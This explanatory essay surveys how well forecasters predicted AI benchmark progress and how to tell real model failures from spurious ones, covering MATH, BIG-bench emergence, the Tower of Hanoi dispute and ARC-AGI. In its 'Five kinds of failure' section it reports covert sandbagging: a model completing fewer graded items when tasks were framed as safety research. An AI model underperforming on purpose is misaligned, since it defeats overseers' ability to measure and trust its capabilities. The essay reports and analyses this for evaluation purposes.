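Steinhardt also looked for specific ways models could improve. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva solved at least 68% of problems in one or more of its 256 attempts, but the majority vote was right on only 43.4%. A better way of choosing among the attempts could therefore add many points without improving the model itself. Steinhardt's research group considered further training, larger models and better prompts in the same way, and the median estimate from this exercise was also 71%.

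Steinhardt's final forecasts were 73% for MATH, after adjusting slightly toward the predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus, and 82% for MMLU. The results were 69.6% and 86.4%. Hypermind's forecasters, who had access to the same information, predicted 64.1% and 72.5%. Steinhardt rates their MATH forecast as the better of the two because its range was narrower and still contained the result, but the MMLU result fell far outside their range. Steinhardt acknowledges that two forecasts are too few to show that the method works, and some of the reasoning was wrong. Better selection among attempts did add about 10 points in the OpenAI work, but the forecasting rules excluded that result because of the data it used.

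The method was also less useful over longer periods. In 2022 the median Metaculus forecast for MATH in 2025 was 88%, about 9 points below R1's score on MATH-500. Hypermind's 2021 forecast for the same date was also too low, by a much larger margin.

A larger test of forecasters began in 2022, when a tournament on risks to humanity brought together 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on other topics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities they gave to the outcomes that occurred. The superforecasters gave 9.3% to the outcome on MATH and 7.2% to the one on MMLU, while the experts gave 21.4% and 25%. Both groups were even more surprised when AI reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters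 had given that outcome a 2.3% probability and the experts 8.6%.

Some of the superforecasters' early pessimism came from an out-of-date starting point. In the first round, before they took Minerva into account, their 95th percentile forecast for MATH in 2024 was 55%, less than 5 points above Minerva's score.

Across all 38 resolved questions, a simple program that extended the current trend did better than individual forecasters, but so did a program that predicted no change. The first result therefore isn't strong support for relying on rates. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slowly changing quantities, such as carbon capture, which were easy for both programs to predict. The no-change program would have failed completely on MATH.

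### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Later forecasters had longer records to work with and did better. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes a survey on AI progress in 2025 that the website AI Digest ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, with 421 participants. OpenAI announced o3, a powerful reasoning model, during the survey. The table gives the results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, with the best score after the o3 announcement in parentheses where it changed.

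| Benchmark | Best score during the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems, where 1 is the human baseline | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified: problems in real software | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |

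The forecasts were 20 points too low for Cybench, about 13 too low for OSWorld and 7 too high for SWE-bench Verified. The forecasts for the other two benchmarks were almost exact. Forecasters also judged their uncertainty fairly well. Their 80% ranges contained the result between 70% and 87% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

The errors on Cybench partly support the argument for forecasting from rates of progress. Some people who explained their forecasts had reasoned from how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected companies not to publish high scores on a hacking test. On OSWorld, the cautious forecasters thought models would struggle with images of the screen, but models can do many of the tasks without those images.

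On SWE-bench Verified, people relied too heavily on the trend. Some predicted a score of about 90%, arguing that scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve. Epoch AI considers their arguments sound and has no firm explanation for why the actual score was lower.

The median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate overall, but the median was about 30% too low among forecasts made before the o3 announcement and about 10% too high among those made afterward. The record had jumped from 2% to 24% within a month or so of the benchmark's release, and a single jump is a poor basis for a trend. Epoch AI's author overestimated by more, expecting in May 2025 that the score would be clearly above 50% by the end of the year.

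The starting and final scores were not fully comparable either. The starting score of 24% came from OpenAI's own test of o3. Epoch AI measured the final score, and it never got more than 18.7% from o3. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025. A trend line through scores like these partly reflects changes in the test.

Most of the people who took the survey had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who expected this soonest predicted faster progress on benchmarks, but they were no more accurate than the rest. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, a group known for its scenarios of very rapid progress, finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. According to the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, each did worst on a benchmark where they had predicted too much progress. Cotra, who came third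 in the survey, reported the same tendency on Planned Obsolescence, with forecasts that were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Cotra had made the FrontierMath forecast a week before o3.

AI Digest's survey for 2026 closed on January 25, and its questions are about scores at the end of the year. Some individual forecasts for 2026 have already proved too low. In January Cotra predicted that by December AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours about half the time. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that this already looked clearly too cautious by early March. Cotra had also expected that AI would still be unable to write a paper that a top mathematics journal would accept. By the summer that looked wrong too, although on closer inspection Cotra decided the case was less clear.

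## Telling real failures from apparent ones on BIG-bench and the Tower of Hanoi

Early models solved only about 7% of the problems on MATH, but their scores showed a weak upward trend with model size. On many other tasks, early models of every size did no better than guessing, so there was no trend to extrapolate. BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests for language models, includes dozens of such tasks. As developers built larger models, scores on some of these tasks stayed near chance at first and then rose sharply.

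Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. One of their examples is a BIG-bench test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, as did Google's LaMDA models with fewer than 68 billion. Scores for unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian rose in much the same way. The small models' results could not be used to predict whether a larger model would succeed, or at what size.

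Failures like these are easy to misdiagnose. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, the SuperGLUE task of judging whether a word has the same sense twice, even at its full 175 billion parameters and with a worked example in the prompt. Its developers suspected the problem was that the model processes text only from left to right, and suggested training one that works in both directions. PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model with the same basic left-to-right design, later scored above chance.

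The size at which an ability appears also depends on how developers train the model. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while GPT-3 and LaMDA models more than twice as large did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may be part of the reason.

### Jumps that come from the scoring

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that researchers had created many of these jumps by scoring answers as all or nothing. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a few digits. Suppose an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, whatever happens with the others. Then

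probability that the whole answer is right = p^L

For an answer of five tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens right, on average | 2.5 | 4 | 4.75 |
| Whole answer right | 3% | 33% | 77% |

Between the last two columns, the model gets less than one more token right on average, but its score rises by more than 40 points. Improvement is almost invisible at the low end, because a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.2 gets only about 3 answers in 10,000 completely right, and a test with a few hundred questions would probably record a score of zero. The formula assumes that tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true of real answers, but it roughly reproduces the published jumps.

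Multiple-choice questions can produce the same effect without a long answer. The usual score is 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. On a question with two options, a model that raises the probability of the right one from 45% to 55% goes from 0 to 1. Its Brier score, here the squared difference between 1 and that probability, changes only from 0.30 to 0.20 (lower is better).

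Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same answers by the number of tokens that would have to change to make them correct, scores rose steadily with model size instead of jumping. After generating more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance under all-or-nothing scoring. On BIG-bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and the usual multiple-choice score. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score.

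Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps where nobody had reported any. Small networks that classify handwritten characters improve smoothly with size, but they seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when the researchers gave credit only for classifying several characters in a row correctly. Chance may also explain some of the published jumps, because BIG-bench's about 220 tasks, roughly 40 scoring rules and 10 families of models give almost 90,000 combinations in which one could appear.

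### What the scoring objection leaves open

The jump in all-or-nothing scores can still matter when per-token accuracy rises smoothly, because someone who needs a correct sum has little use for one with four of its five digits right. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best scoring rule depends on what people want from the answer. They also say that models may still have emergent abilities, and that they could not test several models with claimed jumps, including PaLM, because those models were private.

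Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. On six BIG-bench tasks, they measured cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model gives the right answer a higher probability. The loss fell as models grew, even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But this trend did not explain why scores started to rise at a particular size or let anyone predict that size. Quanta Magazine also reported that other scientists did not think Schaeffer and colleagues had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

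Later studies found some jumps that remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models by their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly they predict ordinary text, instead of by their size. On three BIG-bench tasks, models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters began to improve only after this loss fell below a threshold. In the paper's other tests, the threshold remained under continuous scoring. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models learned addition from different random starting points, and their results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), several continuous measures of a model's output, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point.

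Other researchers accept that scores jump but doubt that a new ability is responsible. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Lu and colleagues, who attribute the apparent abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), scores on easy and hard questions can also move in opposite directions as models grow, so that the overall score seems flat.

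*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, suggests checking whether a jump in score persists with a different scoring rule, different subsets of the questions and different prompts, and then looking for a mechanism inside the model that could cause it. Most of the BIG-bench cases have not passed the first check, the change of scoring rule. A measure that gives partial credit may show forecasters a trend before the headline score moves.

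### Four puzzles and a collapse

By the same arithmetic, a score can fall from nearly perfect to nearly zero if answers get longer while per-token accuracy stays the same. This possibility is central to the dispute over a widely reported Apple paper.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) chose four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. They wanted tests whose difficulty they could control and whose answers models were unlikely to have memorized.

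| Puzzle | Task | Length of the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of N disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^N − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers along a line with one empty space | (N + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Take N actors and their N agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 moves for N = 3 |
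| Blocks World | Rearrange N blocks, moving only the top block of a stack | Grows roughly in proportion to N |

They compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary counterpart, V3. They also ran OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller DeepSeek model. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A program replayed the moves, and a single illegal move made the attempt a failure.

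On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, while writing less. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored close to zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk version, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

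Two other results seemed harder to explain as slips. As puzzles approached the size at which a model's accuracy collapsed, its reasoning became shorter, although it had plenty of tokens left. When Shojaee and colleagues included a solution method in the prompt, accuracy collapsed at about the same size. They concluded that reasoning models do not develop problem-solving skills that generalize, and that current methods may be meeting fundamental barriers. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, argued in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, that even the newest models could not reason reliably about problems unlike those in their training data.

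### Output limits and impossible crossings

The best-known reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), came out the same month. Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply's clearest point is that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for all the larger puzzles, but under the rules such a boat cannot take six or more pairs across. Every model therefore scored zero on those versions.

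Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi solutions were too long for the models to write out. At about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes roughly 41,000 tokens, and a 13-disk solution takes roughly 82,000, which is over the limit. But an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,600, so the limit can't explain a collapse there. In an early version of the reply, Lawsen had assumed that models write out the whole list of moves again at every step. They would then have reached the limit at about seven disks, close to the observed collapse, but commenters pointed out that models don't do this. Lawsen then argued that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write, citing an output in which one stopped "to avoid making this too long".

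Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and most of the programs were correct. Lawsen admits that the sample was small. The result suggests that the models had learned the method, although it is famous and probably appeared many times in their training data.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but kept their conclusion. Most models already failed River Crossing with three pairs, and in the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi the first wrong move typically came after only 40 or 50 of the 255 moves. Lawsen's explanation doesn't fit these failures, because a model that merely stopped early would leave a short list of legal moves. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes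 a separate test with up to eight disks in which no output was cut short.

They also responded to the suggestion that the method in the prompt didn't help because models already knew it. Checker Jumping is less familiar, and supplying a method didn't help there either. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the two sets of instructions differ. The Tower of Hanoi instructions generate the right moves directly, but the Checker Jumping instructions describe a search that tries possible moves and backs out of dead ends, so a model that followed them exactly would still have most of the work to do.

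Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached, so that no single answer was long. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, running into trouble at four disks. They rarely broke the rules but often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

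When tested only on solvable versions of River Crossing, by contrast, the model reliably handled as many as 100 pairs with a four-place boat, which can take about 200 moves. It also had little trouble with the two-place boat, including the three-pair version that Apple's models had failed. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a three-place boat, where few sequences of moves work, so the length of a solution is a poor guide to a puzzle's difficulty.

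### How small errors accumulate

The rebuttals do not explain the failures at eight disks. One possibility is that the models can produce the right procedure but occasionally make an error in carrying it out. *BeyondBench* (2025) includes a transcript of what may be such an error, in which a small Qwen model working on seven disks made 22 legal moves, then put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. Its output continued with invalid moves and marked the puzzle as solved at move 63, although seven disks require at least 127 moves.

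If slips were independent, accuracy would fall as p^L, as in the BIG-bench example. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that this formula fits poorly. They propose that small errors build up in the attention mechanism, the part of a language model that determines which earlier tokens matter for the next one. The model writes a wrong token once the combined error crosses a threshold. Their formula has two parameters: a noise rate, r, and the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. With two such directions, it simplifies to

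accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (rc²))

where c is the length of the task. The table compares the two formulas for a model that solves the seven-disk puzzle half the time, taking the number of moves as the length.

| Disks | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 31 | 63 | 127 | 255 | 511 |
| Accuracy with independent errors | 84% | 71% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| Accuracy with accumulating errors | >99% | 94% | 50% | 16% | 4% |

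When errors accumulate, accuracy stays close to 100% for longer and then drops faster. This is closer to what Shojaee and colleagues saw, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks and scored close to zero with eight or more. Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula with three reasoning models, eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts. It usually fit well but failed completely on one task. They present the formula as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses.

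Shojaee and colleagues had tried to rule out random errors by running R1 at temperature zero, a setting at which a model always writes its most probable next token. R1's accuracy still collapsed at eight disks. With the usual random sampling, R1 did slightly better, solving 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. But temperature zero removes only the randomness in choosing a token. If small errors inside the model have already made a wrong token the most probable one, the model will still write it.

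One of Apple's findings is evidence against the explanation that errors simply accumulate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with 12. The early moves are no harder with more disks, so if the error rate per move were constant, the first mistake should not come earlier. The model may have applied its method inconsistently, or reasoned less carefully when the puzzle looked long.

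### Newer models on long tasks

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. Accuracy again dropped sharply, often by more than 50%, once a puzzle passed a certain level of difficulty. They argue that a model that really follows an algorithm should get worse gradually, so a sudden drop suggests brittle shortcuts. But each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi doubles the number of moves, and they note themselves that even a fixed chance of error per move then makes success fall sharply, which undercuts their argument.

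Results on other long tasks suggest that the point of collapse moves from one generation of models to the next. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tests whether models can follow chains of linked facts. DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning failed badly as problems grew, while GPT-5-mini and the reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.2 had error rates of about 1% even at the largest size. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tests models on logical proofs. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below 40% on the longest problems, but Gemini 3.1 stayed nearly perfect.

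These tests use different tasks, so their results don't yield a single rate of progress, but they make a fundamental barrier less likely. The collapse at eight disks is a result for particular models of early 2025, just as 6.9% on MATH was a result for the models of 2021.

### Five kinds of failure

Both disputes involve a distinction between competence, which is what a system knows or can do, and performance, which is what it does on a particular test. Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), argues that researchers who compare people and machines have neglected this distinction. A fair comparison should remove superficial obstacles for both people and machines. The long list of categories, for example, was such an obstacle for the untrained ImageNet annotators.

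In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), Millière and Rathkopf use the name "auxiliary oversight" for the related mistake of assuming that a model that fails a test must lack the ability the test is meant to measure. The model may have failed because of some other demand of the test. For example, a model that gives grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones may still do badly when a prompt asks it to judge grammar explicitly.

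METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, applies this idea in its guidance on testing for dangerous abilities, which recommends sorting failures by how easily testers can fix them (METR, 2024). A failure with an easy fix is "spurious", and one with no obvious fix is probably a limit of the model. This is a useful start, but the BIG-bench and Apple cases need finer categories because different causes require different checks.

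| Cause of failure | What happens | Check that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | The model cannot do the task under any fair conditions | It also fails short, simple cases that need the same skill, whatever the prompt, tools or format |
| Weak elicitation | The prompt, tools or computing time don't bring out an ability the model has | A better setup, chosen on practice tasks, raises the score on new tasks |
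| Faulty task or scoring | The task has no solution, or good answers get no credit | Someone confirms that each task can be solved, reads the rejected answers and tries another scoring rule |
| Unreliability | The model can do each step but sometimes makes a mistake | It succeeds on single steps and on some repeated attempts, and fails more often as tasks get longer |
| Withheld effort | The model stops early or does worse work than it could | The result changes when testers change only the stated purpose of the task, or ask the model to continue |

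The impossible river crossings were faulty tasks, and so were the Tower of Hanoi puzzles whose solutions exceeded the output limit. According to Lawsen, the original Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution although the grading program accepted any valid one, so a model that followed the instructions had to solve a much harder problem. Faulty scoring also affects practical benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, where some tests reject correct programs.

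Weak elicitation can hide much of a model's ability, as it did on MATH until researchers tested davinci-002 with better methods. But testers can fool themselves if they keep adjusting a prompt until the model passes a particular test. In AXRP's podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), Barnes, of METR, describes a safeguard in which testers first remove spurious failures on a development set of tasks, then run the model on a separate test set and watch for signs that something is still wrong.

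A model can score zero on a task because it lacks the ability or because it is unreliable. If it fails all 25 attempts at a puzzle, its true success rate could still be as high as about 11%. More attempts help separate the two causes, and so does examining the individual steps. In *LEAD* (2026), the prompt explains the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, and the model has to write its next move and the resulting position. Its answers show whether it chose the wrong move or chose correctly and then lost track of the pieces. In one version, the model is given only the current position and has to provide a single move, so earlier mistakes can't build up.

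By these checks, the Tower of Hanoi failures at eight disks look mostly like unreliability. The models solved smaller versions, could write a program for larger ones, and made legal moves for some time before going wrong. But unreliability is a real failure, unlike failing to solve an impossible puzzle. Someone who needs 255 correct moves in a row can't use a model that makes a mistake after 50, even if its method is correct.

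Withheld effort is harder to detect because it can look the same as a model reaching its limit. The shorter reasoning that Shojaee and colleagues saw near the collapse fits either explanation. *Lost in Context* (2026) provides prompts, including Tower of Hanoi problems, for measuring how models respond to long inputs and to the effort a task seems to require. The clearest evidence comes from matched coding tasks. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research.

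### Excusing too many failures

The opposite mistake is to treat every failure as spurious. METR's *Autonomy Evals Guide* warns that testers will overestimate a model if they wrongly excuse its failures and underestimate it if they overlook an easy fix. An underestimate is usually the more dangerous error for a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release, but an overestimate may be worse for a company deciding whether to let a model handle its accounts.

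A good excuse for a model's failure can be tested. If an output limit caused the failure, the model should succeed when each answer is short. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tried this with the Tower of Hanoi, and the model still failed at around eight disks, which is strong evidence against the excuse at that size. On River Crossing, the excuse was that some versions were impossible, and it held up because the model did well once those versions were removed. Lawsen later suggested that models stop because they misjudge their limits, which is harder to test because it could apply to almost any length. If it were right, though, we would expect answers that break off early, and the early wrong moves don't fit that.

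An excuse for a model's failure also doesn't hold if the proposed fix replaces the ability the test was meant to measure. For example, passing a mental arithmetic test with a calculator doesn't show that a model can do mental arithmetic. Shojaee and colleagues give this reason for not letting models write programs to solve the puzzles. Their argument is sound for testing whether a model can carry out a long procedure unaided, but it matters much less for testing whether the model can get the puzzle solved, because most people who use a model for such work would let it write the program.

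People and models should get the same allowances for mistakes. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses a bias that the philosopher Cameron Buckner named "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. Researchers may attribute a person's mistake to tiredness or distraction but take the same mistake by a model as proof that it doesn't understand. Shojaee and colleagues had no human baseline for their puzzles. Many people who understand the Tower of Hanoi would probably make at least one mistake if they had to write down 255 moves without touching the disks.

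## ARC-AGI, a test easy for people and hard for models

ARC puzzles are short, unlike the larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles. Most people can solve a typical one in a few minutes, but for years language models solved almost none.

Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of grids made of colored squares. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. In a made-up example, the first pair starts with a blue shape of three squares and a red shape of five, and only the red shape remains. The second pair starts with a green shape of six squares and a red shape of two, and only the green shape remains. "Keep the red shape" fits the first pair but not the second, while "keep the largest shape" fits both. If the new grid has a yellow shape of four squares and a blue shape of seven, the answer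 is the blue shape alone.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) introduced the puzzles as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Skill at a single task, such as chess, is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce as much skill as they like with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Every ARC puzzle has its own rule, so practice on one should help little with the next. The puzzles rely only on knowledge that people have from birth or early childhood, such as counting and recognizing objects.

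### Three versions and their human testers

Chollet later co-founded ARC Prize, which maintains the benchmark and runs a yearly competition on it. ARC Prize released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025 and a set of interactive games, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. All three versions are meant to be easy for people, but the evidence for this differs between them.

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,729 people online on ARC-AGI-1. On average, they solved 76.2% of the public training puzzles and 64.2% of the harder evaluation puzzles. Of the 800 puzzles, 790 were each solved by at least one person within three attempts. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize tested more than 400 members of the public and kept a puzzle for evaluation only if at least two of them solved it within two attempts. By that standard people score 100%, but a typical individual scores less.

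*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 people played a preview of ARC-AGI-3 in 2025 and completed over 3,900 games. ARC Prize then used controlled tests with people to set the difficulty of the final games, and says people can solve all of them. But the score also depends on how many moves a player makes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

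The table shows some of the scores ARC Prize has measured on puzzles and games it keeps private. ARC Prize's *Results* page gives the latest scores.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – | – |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 18% | – | – |
| December 2024 | o3, preview version | 75.7%; 87.5% with more computing | – | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
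| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020. When ARC-AGI-2 came out, ordinary language models scored about 0% and reasoning models a few percent. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% in the spring of 2026. Models passed 85% on ARC-AGI-1 about five years after its release, on ARC-AGI-2 within 16 months and on ARC-AGI-3 in less than six months. The score above 85% on ARC-AGI-3 depends on a setting that lets the model keep its earlier reasoning.

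The cost per puzzle has also fallen. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 cost about $26 per puzzle when it scored 75.7% and about $4,560 when it scored 87.5%, while a person would do the work for roughly $5. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2 at about $0.20 per puzzle. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the next year's winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. Competition entries have a budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about $0.42 each, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*.

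The ARC-AGI-3 games are far more expensive to run. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released shortly before GPT-6.2, scored 99.9% on them for $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games.

### Scoring a game by the number of moves

An ARC-AGI-3 game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid and comes with no instructions. The player must work out what the moves do and what the goal is, then complete a series of levels that combine the same rules in harder ways. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games, 55 that ARC Prize uses for its own tests, and 55 more for the competition.

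A model's score on a level compares the number of moves it made with a human baseline, which ARC Prize takes from around the middle of its testers' results:

level score = (human moves / AI moves)², up to a maximum of 115%

A level that the model doesn't complete scores zero, and later levels count for more in a game's total. If the human baseline is 10 moves, the formula gives:

| AI moves | 9 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 20 | 100 |
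|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level score | 115% | 100% | 69% | 51% | 25% | 1% |

The last column is an example from the benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Someone who completes every level but needs 44% more moves than the baseline scores 48%, the same as OpenAI's estimate for the average tester. A score near zero can therefore mean a model can't play the games or plays them very inefficiently. Squaring also makes late improvement look sudden. Going from 100 moves to 20 adds 24 points, while going from 20 to 10 adds 75.

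The test counts only moves in the game, so a model can think for any length of time before each one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that more thinking can save money. In the standard test, Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort, for $48,090, and 62.7% at maximum effort, for $26,098. The maximum-effort run cost less because Astra solved the games in fewer moves. With the setting that preserves its reasoning, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

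### What Chollet said before and after o3

Until late 2024, Chollet treated the low scores as evidence that language models could not adapt to anything new. In his view, a language model stores millions of small programs picked up from human writing. A prompt retrieves the one that fits best, and the model applies it. With the right training data, the model can become good at any particular task, but it can't put together a new program for a problem it has never seen. ARC Prize (2024) presented its competition as an experiment to test whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) needs new ideas.

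Past results supported this view. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, models became vastly larger and better at most things, but their ARC scores rose by only five percentage points. Simple programs that tried combinations of rules had scored as high as 50% years earlier.

OpenAI's o3 changed Chollet's assessment. Writing for ARC Prize on December 20, 2024, he called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and said that people would have to change their intuitions about AI capabilities. He suggested that o3 could do what earlier models could not because it searches through many possible chains of reasoning, each of which works as a new program written in ordinary language. He acknowledged that this was speculation, since OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked.

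Chollet still argued that larger versions of GPT-4 would never have produced such scores, so the result showed that new ideas were necessary. Chollet did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. Chollet expected o3 to score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with a great deal of computing power, and a smart person to score over 95%. Nineteen months later, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

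Much the same happened with ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize studied 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find out why both scored below 1%. In July 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called GPT-5.6's score of 7.8% "scandalous". Less than two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, although with more favorable settings.

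### Was the ability missing?

Such a reversal has at least three possible explanations. Earlier models may have lacked an ability that developers later added. They may have had it all along, in which case the tests failed to bring it out. Or the later models may have solved the benchmark without the ability it was supposed to measure.

The history of ARC-AGI-1 mostly supports the first explanation. Scores hardly moved while developers made models larger, then jumped when they trained models to reason at length. But GPT-4o must have had some of the ability already, because a better test setup raised its score considerably. It scored 9% on the public evaluation puzzles when ARC Prize tested it in the ordinary way. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt had the same model write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the example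 grids, which raised the score to about 50%.

GPT-4o could therefore write down the right rule for many puzzles but rarely found it on the first try. Greenblatt's result doesn't show that GPT-4o could have solved them alone, because ordinary software checked the programs and discarded the bad ones. Reasoning models do more of this work themselves by trying an idea, noticing that it fails and trying another. Chollet was right that models answering immediately couldn't do this reliably, but the low scores were a badly misleading prediction of what developers could build from language models.

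The evidence that tests failed to show an ability the model already had is much stronger for ARC-AGI-3. The harness, the software that connects a model to the games, deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could see a record of its moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest parts. OpenAI's researchers let the model keep its reasoning and had it summarize long records instead of losing the oldest parts. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

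ARC Prize now reports results both from its standard harness and from one that preserves a model's reasoning:

| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
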